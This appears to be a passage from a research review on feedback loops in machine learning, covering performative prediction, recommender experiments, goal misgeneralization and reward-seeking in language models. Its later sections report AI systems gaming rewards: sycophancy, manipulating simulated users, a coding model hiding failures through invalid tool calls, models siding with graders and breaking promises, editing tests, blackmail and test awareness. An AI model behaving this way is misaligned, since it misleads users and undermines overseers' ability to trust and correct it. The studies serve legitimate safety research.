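If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single point from any start, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εβ/γ. When the deployed model changes by δ, the data move by at most εδ, so the slope of the next training objective changes by at most βεδ. Since the objective has a curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βεδ/γ. This is less than δ when ε < γ/β, so differences between models shrink with each round.

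For squared error, β and γ are both 2, and in the example ε = |a|. The condition is therefore |a| < 1, which matches the table.

The theorem's conclusion can fail if any of its three conditions is not met. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with loss yθ, where θ must lie between −1 and 1 and the data respond as y = εθ. A positive θ makes y positive, so the next model is θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the model after it is θ = 1. The sequence alternates forever, however small the positive constant ε is. The loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at −1 or 1, and even a tiny change in y can move it from one to the other.

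Developers often update a model with small gradient steps instead of refitting it completely. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) proves that γ/β is also the exact limit up to which gradient descent is guaranteed to converge. Beyond it, the outcome depends on the problem. In the example with a = −1.5, moving only a fifth of the way to the new best fit halves the distance to the fixed point at 0.4 in each round. With a = 1.5, the distance grows, and smaller steps only slow that growth. Smaller steps therefore help with self-defeating forecasts, like the traffic prediction, but not with strongly self-fulfilling ones.

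A similar feedback loop occurs when generative models train partly on text or images from their predecessors. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining these models converges if the share of generated data is small enough.

### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it brings about produces the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss after its own release. In the example with mean 1 + aθ, the stable and optimal models are the same as long as the spread of the data is fixed. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin in which they differ.

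Each toss has a feature x, which is 1 or −1. The model predicts heads with probability 1/2 + θx, and the true probability is 1/2 + μx + εθx, so the prediction partly fulfills itself. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25, a toss with x = 1 looks like this:

| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance of heads | Mean squared error |
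|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.27 | 77% | 77% | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The optimal model's prediction is ten percentage points too high, but it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict.

Retraining would not find the exaggerated forecast, because its error on the data that the stable model produces is 0.197, compared with the stable model's 0.179. Its error falls to 0.170 only after its release has changed the coin. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of lowering the loss. Learning fits the current data better, and steering moves the data to where the loss is lower. Retraining involves only learning, just as ordinary supervised learning lacks the second term in the acting learner's gradient. They compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point give no evidence against the model, even if a better one exists.

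Stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond weakly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss changes by at most L per unit of change in the data, the two lie within 2Lε/γ of each other.

### Cutoffs and random mixtures

Sensitivity rules out responses that jump, but many decisions depend on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of Wisconsin's public schools, where the likelihood of graduating jumps at a cutoff in the predicted probability.

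In an extreme version, no model is stable. Suppose the school helps students only if their forecast is at most 1/2, and that every student who gets help graduates and no one else does. If the model forecasts 1 for everyone, nobody graduates, so retraining gives a forecast of 0. Everyone then graduates, and retraining gives 1 again.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this by choosing at random among several models. Using no-regret learning, the theory behind DAgger, they prove that a uniform mixture of the models from any no-regret algorithm is stable up to the algorithm's average regret. They assume nothing about how the data respond to the model. In the school example, retraining on all the data so far, instead of only the latest batch, gives the forecasts 1, 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on. The forecasts approach 1/2 while the outcomes keep alternating, and no fixed forecast does noticeably better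 over the whole record.

This kind of stability doesn't imply accuracy, since the error is about the same as that of always guessing 1/2. But it helps explain why repeated retraining need not cause runaway feedback. Finding a single stable model can be much harder. Above the γ/β threshold, the problem is PPAD-complete, and computer scientists believe no efficient general method exists for such problems.

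### Better predictions or easier inputs

Retraining does not select for models that steer their data, but other training procedures might. Krueger and colleagues studied which ones do, using as their main example a news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict, for instance by driving away people with unusual tastes. In reinforcement learning, changing the learner's inputs is usually desirable, but here the developers want only better predictions, and the score rises either way.

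They use four terms for a learner's incentive to behave in some way:

- **Present:** the behavior would improve the learner's score.
- **Hidden:** the learner would not learn the behavior more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training.
- **Revealed:** with enough capacity and training, the learner would learn it more often than chance.
- **Pursued:** the learner actually does it.

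If some types of user are easier to predict than others, the recommender has an incentive to drive away the harder ones. This incentive may stay hidden from an algorithm that gets no data on how its recommendations affect who comes back. Even if the incentive is revealed, the algorithm may not pursue it, because driving those users away may be too hard to learn. A learner's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that the incentive is hidden, so Krueger and colleagues built two "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

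### The unit tests

In the supervised test, a program with no inputs predicts two random numbers. Both have mean zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error at the current step. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance at the next step. This prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current expected squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. A program fails the test if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number.

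The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for cooperating now | Reward for defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2 and raises the next one by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to zero, so only the current reward should matter and the agent should defect. An agent that cooperates has learned to give up current reward for better future inputs, which counts as a failure in this test.

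Plain gradient descent passed the supervised test, and a plain policy-gradient method passed the dilemma test. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning rates. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, including their parameters. With large populations, learners often failed both tests, even though the loss and rewards had not changed. They failed more often when replacements were more frequent.

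Selection can favor learners that steer their data even if no individual learner's updates favor steering. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 soon gets easier data, scores better and is copied. In the terms Soubki and colleagues use, the trait spreads because it covaries with success.

Two further experiments separated possible causes. The first replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient method that maximized reward summed over several steps. Learners then failed only when the sum covered more than one step, which suggests that the longer time scale caused the failure. The second used Q-learning with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent still cooperated most of the time, because its successive moves were correlated. When the estimated value of defecting rises above that of cooperating, the agent defects several times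 in a row. Only the first defection earns 1/2, and the later ones earn −1/2, which lowers the estimate again. This failure occurred only from a special starting point that included one invented memory of defecting. Otherwise, the agent always learned to defect.

### Context swapping and the simulated recommender

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy, so selection no longer favors cooperation. Context swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level without population-based training, and Q-learning passed every time. The main exception was a population of ten with replacement at every step, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

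The simulated news recommender has ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicts which article a visitor will choose and puts one type of article at the top. Users who like the top article become more likely to return, and seeing a topic makes users more interested in it. The user base and its interests therefore shift whatever the algorithm does, and the experiment measures how much population-based training adds to this shift.

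Population-based training made the network accurate sooner. The user base and the users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, the audience had typically collapsed to a single type of user. Higher accuracy does not fully explain the extra shift, because above 60% accuracy, learners with population-based training caused more shift than equally accurate learners without it. Below 60%, they caused less.

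In this simulation, context swapping had no significant effect on the shift under population-based training, and it slowed learning when that training was not used. Krueger and colleagues think the method is unsuitable because the copies of the site develop different audiences, so the best recommendations for one may be wrong for another. This is a serious limitation, since real groups of users differ too. The simulation is also crude, and its results hold only if the user types start out about equally common and the audience changes faster than individual interests do.

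### Recommenders in use

Evidence from real platforms shows that recommenders change the data they learn from, but it does not show that any of them has learned to make its users easier to predict. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) notes that platform policies and short observation periods limit live experiments, and that simulation results depend on the simulation's assumptions.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyzes an experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms. In spring 2022, 28 celebrities recorded clips that urged viewers to go to sleep. For about a week, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, those assigned to the campaign spent 14.75% more time on the app in those hours than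 the control group, and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, their late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had rarely shown some users celebrity content, so it had little data on whether they liked it. The campaign made it show them that content, and retraining on their responses changed later feeds. Reward-trained agents also lack data on options they never choose.

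Because the campaign was randomly assigned, the evidence that it changed behavior for weeks is convincing. The retraining step is an inference from the feeds, because the researchers did not observe the model's updates. This inference does not fully fit the recommendations in the eight weeks after the campaign, when the share about games rose by 3.9% but the share about celebrities rose by only 0.6%. More late-night viewing could also change the mix of videos without any retraining. If the explanation is right, the system learned tastes that people already had rather than steering people toward new ones.

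There is better evidence that feeds can change people. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X (nearly 5,000, according to Bocconi University) to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithmic feed increased users' engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. It also led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after switching the algorithm off, so data collected later would still reflect the change. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effect. Neither result shows whether the shift made users easier to predict or whether training favored the shift for that reason.

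### Chatbots trained on user feedback

Chatbot developers also train on their users' reactions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small trial before release seemed to like the new model, but OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after launch. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The incident shows that user approval can reward the wrong behavior, but it is weak evidence about the ratings alone because of the other changes.

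In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of ratings by repeatedly retraining an 8-billion-parameter model on conversations with simulated users. In therapy-style chats, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who rewarded encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded it, the model learned to recognize them from their background and behaved normally with the rest.

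Another of their tasks comes closer to steering. The user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The trained model left out the risks, and users went ahead much more often, so its advice changed the people who would rate its later replies. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, and language models played all the users. The experiment shows that training can produce such a strategy if it leads to higher ratings, but not how often it would do so with real people. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations helped somewhat, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

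Cursor's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding model that the company can retrain and release as often as every five hours, using rewards based on users' responses. At first, the training program discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a broken command to read a file. The model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts then never received a negative reward.

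In effect, the model's actions determined which of its failures entered its training data. This can happen without any plan to deceive. If honest attempts at hard tasks earn negative rewards, they become less likely, and broken calls become more likely even though they cause no update themselves. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

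Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because users complain when their code doesn't work. That probably holds for code, where failure is easy to see, but OpenAI's users initially liked the flattering model.

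## What this means for the goals an agent learns

Cursor's coding model made broken tool calls on tasks that it was likely to fail, and those failures then dropped out of its training data. Training could similarly fail to correct a wrong goal if the agent seldom enters the situations where that goal leads to a low reward. Whether agents that learn from their own actions end up with less stable goals than models trained on fixed data depends partly on what "stable" means.

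### Three meanings of a stable objective

The training signal is stable if the rule that scores the learner doesn't change. This is common even when the learner's actions affect its data, as in reinforcement learning with a fixed reward rule. In DAgger, the expert also gives a state the same label in every round, although the states in the dataset keep changing. In offline Q-learning, by contrast, the recorded steps stay the same but the targets change with the learner's estimates.

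A learned goal is persistent if it stays the same as training continues. A stable signal does not guarantee persistence. In Geodesic's toy model, the reward for each option is fixed, but the agent first learns to do the task faithfully and later switches to a hack that earns slightly more reward.

A learned goal generalizes if the agent still pursues it in situations unlike those in training. An agent can keep the same goal throughout training and still behave in unintended ways afterwards, because two goals that lead to the same actions in training can lead to different actions elsewhere.

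Researchers usually infer an agent's goal from its behavior, by working out which reward function would best explain its choices, because they cannot read the goal directly from the neural network's parameters.

### How acting can protect a wrong goal

The argument is that acting makes goals less stable because the agent's behavior determines which situations test its goal. For example, a hypothetical delivery car earns a reward of 1 for leaving a parcel at the right address and 0 otherwise. On the valley road, the right house always has its porch light on, and on the hill road it never does. At the start of training, the car takes the hill road on 10% of its trips. On either road, it heads for a lit house on 90% of trips instead of reading the address.

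The car fails only when it takes the hill road and heads for a lit house on the same trip. The average reward is therefore 1 − h × w, where h is the share of trips on the hill road and w is the share on which the car heads for a lit house. Training can raise the reward by lowering either h or w. If one adjustable score controls each share, the softmax rule gives these updates:

- **Hill road:** −w × h(1 − h), or −0.081 at the start.
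- **Lit house:** −h × w(1 − w), or −0.009 at the start.

The score for the hill road therefore falls nine times as fast as the score for the wrong goal. The outcome would be very different if a dispatcher chose the road and kept sending the car up the hill on 10% of trips. With exact updates and a learning rate of 1, the two cars look like this after 1,000 updates:

| Who chooses the road | Trips on the hill road | Trips aimed at a lit house | Average reward |
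|---|---|---|---|
| The car | 0.1% | 83% | 99.9% |
| The dispatcher | 10% | 1.3% | 99.9% |

The two cars earn almost the same reward, but the first would generalize badly. In a town with unlit porches, it would usually deliver to the wrong house. Its training signal never changed, and its wrong goal was fairly persistent.

The example depends on the car losing no reward by avoiding the hill road. If the road were a shortcut that earned extra reward, the car would tend to keep using it, and the failures there would keep correcting the goal. An entropy bonus would also keep some hill trips in the data. A fixed dataset is safer only if it covers the hill road, since a log from drivers who never went there would leave the same ambiguity about the goal.

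### How acting can correct or preserve a goal

The argument for stability is that acting exposes errors that fixed data can hide. For example, an online Q-learner that overrates an action tends to try it and get less reward than it predicted. A wrong goal can similarly lead an agent to the places where that goal fails. If the hill had more porch lights than the valley, a car that looked for lights might often drive up the hill and quickly learn that lights are a poor guide.

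This correction happens only if the wrong goal earns less reward than the right one in places the agent visits. Reading the address and looking for a light earn the same reward on the valley road, so more valley trips would give the agent no reason to prefer one over the other. The tandem experiments measured only competence, so they don't show whether acting corrects goals.

The other part of the case is that on-policy training may change the model less. It changes the probabilities of responses that the model already produces, whereas supervised fine-tuning can pull the model towards responses it would almost never have written. A smaller change may leave more of the model's earlier behavior intact. That helps if the starting model already had good goals, but it would also preserve bad ones.

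### CoinRun and the level designers

The best-known example of an agent that learned the wrong goal comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), in which Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a small network with reinforcement learning to play CoinRun. In this video game, a character starts at the left of a level and has to pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was at the right-hand end of every training level.

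When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent still avoided the obstacles skillfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal. Falling into pits in the new levels would instead be a failure of capability.

Their formal definition compares two explanations of the agent's behavior. The first is a mixture of goal-directed agents, each of which pursues some reward function R:

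p_agt(τ) = Σ over R of p(τ | R) × η(R),

where τ is the sequence of states and actions in an episode and η(R) is the prior probability of R. The second is a similar mixture of policies that don't pursue any goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the reward in the new environment is low and, on average, the goal-directed explanation makes the agent's behavior more likely. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each candidate goal.

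The ambiguity in CoinRun came from the design of the levels, not from how the agent gathered its data. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, so no way of playing them could have produced an example of a coin somewhere else. Recordings of an expert player in the same levels would have been equally ambiguous, because a player who goes for the coin also goes right. Langosco and colleagues did not train a model on such recordings, so we cannot tell from their experiment whether learning from its own actions made the agent's problem better or worse.

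The designers also provided the remedy. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent go for it much more reliably, and higher percentages helped more. The agent could not avoid these levels, just as the car could not avoid the hill road when the dispatcher chose the route.

Their other experiments produced ambiguity in different ways:

- **A corner or the cheese:** In one set of mazes, a piece of cheese was always in the upper right corner. With randomly placed cheese, the agent still went to that corner. Even when the training mazes placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, the agent continued to rely on location until the region was quite large.
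- **Color or shape:** An agent that had learned to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Neither choice was clearly wrong, since training had never separated color from shape.
- **Keys or chests:** An agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent tried to collect all the keys before it opened the remaining chests.

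In CoinRun, two parts of the network learned different substitutes for the coin. The part that chooses actions learned to move right, and the part that estimates future reward relied on location. A single agent may therefore not have one well-defined goal.

Fixed datasets can contain the same kind of ambiguity. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a classifier that was supposed to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognize which hospital had taken them.

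### Goals that outlast their training

Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on a single task, but developers usually train a language model in several stages. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied how training on a sequence of tasks affects an agent's goals. Their agents saw small mazes as images and moved through them to reach an object with a certain color and shape, such as a red cross. The agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step.

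They trained 12 agents on one object each and made eight copies of each agent, continuing to train each copy on a different second object, which gave 108 agents in total. They then gave every agent a choice between two objects in new mazes. The objects came from a set of 24, some in colors or shapes the agents had never seen, and each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 possible pairs.

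The agents' preferences were mostly consistent, even though training had never offered them a choice. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of held-out pairs.

The agent often stayed attracted to features of the first goal after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the second goal's new feature gained less value than it otherwise would have. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences considerably.

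Brown and Young reproduced these patterns with a model that has only a few adjustable values. In each stage, they update these values in the direction that would increase reward. A simplified version shows why the order matters. In this version, an agent's attraction to an object is the sum of one value for its color and one for its shape. Training raises both by the same amount until the sum reaches 4.

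| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

In the second row, the agent already values red at 2 when it starts on the red ring, so it needs to learn only 2 more points, which it divides between red and ring. It ends up more attracted to crosses than to rings, although rings were its most recent goal.

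Real features differ in how easily agents learn them. Shape usually mattered more than color, and the cross mattered most. Langosco and colleagues' agent instead followed color when it chose the yellow gem, so a preference for one kind of feature may not carry over between environments or networks.

These results are good evidence that early goals can persist and affect how later ones generalize. They don't isolate the effect of self-gathered data, because all the agents learned by acting. Brown and Young relate the weak learning of new features to gradient starvation, in which features a network already relies on suppress the learning of others. Gradient starvation also happens in supervised learning, so an imitator trained in two stages on fixed recordings might behave similarly. The second stage of training also didn't push the two-stage agents to give up their old preference, because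 its mazes contained only the new goal.

### Forgetting in reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the two kinds of training. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. Using the same prompts, some copies learned from fixed answers and others learned with GRPO, with a reward only for success. The researchers then tested how well the models still did on other tasks, such as common-sense reasoning and coding for the language model, or opening and closing drawers for the robot.

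The trade-off between learning and forgetting depends on training settings, so researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best results of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at each level of forgetting. With reinforcement learning, performance on old tasks stayed nearly unchanged as performance on the new one improved. Supervised fine-tuning improved the new skill but worsened old ones. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss on other tasks.

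Shenfeld and colleagues found that the best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from those of the starting model. They measure this distance with the KL divergence,

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ over y of π₀(y) × log(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the fine-tuned one and y ranges over the possible answers. Other candidates, such as the size of the change in the parameters, did not predict forgetting consistently.

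They studied this further in a small image task in which a network has to name a digit, but any even digit counts as correct for an even one and any odd digit for an odd one. Many different sets of answers therefore earn a perfect score. For a hypothetical image of a 4, a starting model might give a probability of 45% to "4", 15% to "8" and 40% to odd digits. The following four models are all right 99% of the time:

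| Fine-tuned model | Probability of "4" | Probability of "8" | KL divergence from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the original ratio of "4" to "8" | 74% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Softmax reward training with exact updates | 93% | 6% | 1.3 |
| Fixed labels that mostly say "4" | 98% | 1% | 1.5 |
| Fixed labels that mostly say "8" | 1% | 98% | 2.9 |

Reward training stays fairly close to the starting model because it increases the probability of correct answers that the model already favors. Training on fixed labels can move the model much further if the labels contain an answer it would rarely give. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, policy gradients reach the solution closest to the starting model. In the softmax example, policy gradients end near that solution but give the more common answer more probability than it does.

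In their digit experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. In the language models, it explained 71%. They also built fixed labels that achieve perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, like the first row of the table. Supervised training on those labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

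Shenfeld and colleagues ran two further tests to separate the effect of acting from other differences between the methods. Reinforcement learning also uses negative examples, which lower the probability of wrong answers, and another group had credited these for the reduced forgetting. In the first test, they therefore compared on-policy and off-policy methods, each with and without negative examples. The on-policy methods kept old skills better, even without negative examples. In the second, they trained a model by supervised learning on answers from a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. The newly trained model had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as the model that wrote the answers.

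The four-way comparison comes close to isolating the effect of self-gathered data, because the prompts and the starting model stay the same. But together with the second test, it suggests that acting matters mainly because it produces answers close to the model's own, and that suitable fixed answers can have the same effect. Tang and colleagues' replay of a language model's training supports this too. The experiments measured skills rather than goals. A model that keeps its old skills might also keep its old goals, but this is an extrapolation.

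A model trained with reinforcement learning can drift away from the starting model. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Koller (2026) studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as a unit test, scores each answer. Models trained this way sometimes reason in strange or seemingly nonsensical language. Koller proves that this drift can grow without limit under RLVR but not under supervised fine-tuning. In experiments, the drift occurred when the model had to learn reasoning that the starting model could not produce.

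The two findings are compatible. If a good solution lies near the starting model, on-policy training tends to find it. If a new task needs behavior far from the starting model, checking only the final answer does not limit how the reasoning changes along the way, but fixed examples in ordinary language do. Koller also proves that restricting language drift restricts the expected reward, so keeping a model's reasoning readable may reduce its performance.

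### Reward-seeking at four points in one run

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because in training the grader usually rewards what users and developers want. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether their behavior shifted to match.

They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks that treat some claim as true. One copy of the model read that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of writing Python code, and that users prefer ordinary loops. Another copy read the opposite. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, define the grader gap as

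rate of f when the grader prefers f and the other party opposes it − rate of f when the preferences are reversed,

where f is the feature in question, such as list comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The documents must put the grader's taste in conflict with another party's, because a model that learns only about the grader's taste might assume that users share it and change its style to serve them. In early experiments without an opposing party, the method could not identify whom a model was trying to please.

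To check the method, the researchers fine-tuned three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy sided with the party it had learned to please. The copy trained to please users showed this preference less clearly on the other three tests, possibly because gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader. All three copies learned from fixed examples that the researchers had filtered for the desired preference, so a model can learn to please the grader without gathering its own data.

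They then tested four checkpoints, versions of the model saved at different points in one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and had no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference. The parties were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation.

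Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in favor of the grader over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three parties changed comparatively little. If later models had simply learned more from the documents, those gaps would probably have grown too. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on short Python tasks and on a test about broken promises, but weaker and more mixed on two other tests.

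The researchers also used documents about honesty. In the broken-promises test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Breaks its promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing the task | Breaks its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
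| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the late checkpoint, 87% was close to its rate before it read any documents. The large gap arose mainly because the model became honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Its honesty in an ordinary safety test could therefore depend on what it thinks the test rewards. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify reports, gave a similar result.

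Simpler measurements would have missed the difference. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints of the run reasoned openly about graders at similar rates, in 30% and 32% of transcripts.

This study shows that reward-seeking increased during one run, but it doesn't isolate the effect of self-gathered data. The reward, the model's abilities and the amount of training on tasks with a grader all changed together, and the study had no comparison model trained on fixed examples for the same length of time. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition could help separate these factors. The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations, such as longer reasoning giving the model more chances to recall the documents.

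Training that directly rewards cheating had a larger effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests that scored them. Averaged over the three opposing parties, the gap in favor of the grader on list comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. Each comparison uses the same starting model, so the training is a likely cause. But the training combined a reward for cheating with self-gathered data, so it is unclear which was responsible.

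### The attempt to reproduce it on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji reported that an attempt to reproduce the increase with Olmo 3, a model family from the research institute Ai2, did not find it. The attempt took place during ARENA 9.0, a training course in AI safety research. According to Ai2's *Olmo 3*, the institute released the whole development process as well as the finished models, so outsiders can compare versions saved before and after RLVR.

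The increase in o3 could be specific to its training tasks or to the amount of reinforcement learning in that run. The method could also have missed an increase here, since Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training extensively and warned that a null result on a new model would be hard to interpret. The null result is at least evidence that RLVR does not always produce a measurable increase. Like the o3 study, this one compares different amounts of reinforcement learning. It does not compare learning from one's own actions with learning from a fixed dataset.

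Olmo 3 shows a related change in how often it mentions that it might be in a test. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of Olmo 3* measured this on five safety benchmarks. The rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during a stage of preference training, and rose again during RLVR. It roughly doubled between the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1, which differ only in that Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of RLVR.

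The comparison between the two versions is unusually well controlled because their earlier training and data were the same. It supports the view that more RLVR makes models more likely to recognize tests, although a model can recognize a test without trying to please its grader. Test awareness also rose during supervised fine-tuning, which shows that fixed data can have the same effect.

Fixed data can also pass on traits from the model that wrote them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three unwanted traits in a version of Google's Gemini that had gone through only supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived scenario. They traced the last two largely to the teacher model whose responses served as training data. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's responses with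 another model's removed the trait, but deleting those prompts did not. A student can thus acquire tendencies from fixed data even if developers try to filter them out. If the teacher learned those tendencies by reinforcement learning, the student's fixed data still reflect the effects of the teacher's own actions.

### Training on beneficial behavior

Reinforcement learning can also strengthen goals that developers want. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, tested this with 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. The researchers created difficult conversations in 12 fields, each with criteria for a good response. In their main experiment, these conversations replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement-learning data. A comparison model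 had the same starting point and amount of computation but trained only on ordinary data.

The model with the beneficial training did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did statistically significantly better on 30 tests and significantly worse on three.

Jagadeesh and colleagues then limited the conversations to health and ran 19 tests on other subjects. The resulting model did better on 17 of them. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 14% to 40%. This makes it unlikely that the model only learned the right answers for a few familiar topics.

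In another control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and found no significant improvement on ten representative tests. This shows that the reward mattered, not just the prompts. The control can't isolate the effect of self-gathered data, because all the models learned from their own responses. Testing that effect called for a comparison with supervised fine-tuning on good responses to the same prompts, which was missing.

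Some of the improvement could come from caution or awareness of being tested. The beneficial model refused more requests than the comparison model, including 2.7% of everyday requests versus 1.5%. But it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when counting only questions that neither model refused. It also did better on 14 of 16 tests based on real user data, though by only 3.6 points on average. A reward-seeking model would also score well on many safety tests. The researchers did not measure whether the beneficial model's behavior changes with its beliefs about the grader, which Højmark and colleagues' method could check.

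In the first of the study's two persistence tests, a prompt told each model to play a harmful medical adviser. The comparison model's average score on five health tests fell from 0.395 to 0.144, and the beneficial model's fell from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally well to a prompt that encouraged careful medical advice, so the beneficial model had not become harder to steer in general.

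In the second test, further training taught the models to give bad medical advice. The researchers compared the beneficial model with a model from before reinforcement learning. The table shows how much their scores fell:

| Test | Model before reinforcement learning | Model after beneficial training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, medical conversations | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
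| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Following OpenAI's rules for model behavior | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, as intended, but the damage spread much less in the beneficial model. This fits Brown and Young's finding that earlier goals can persist through later training.

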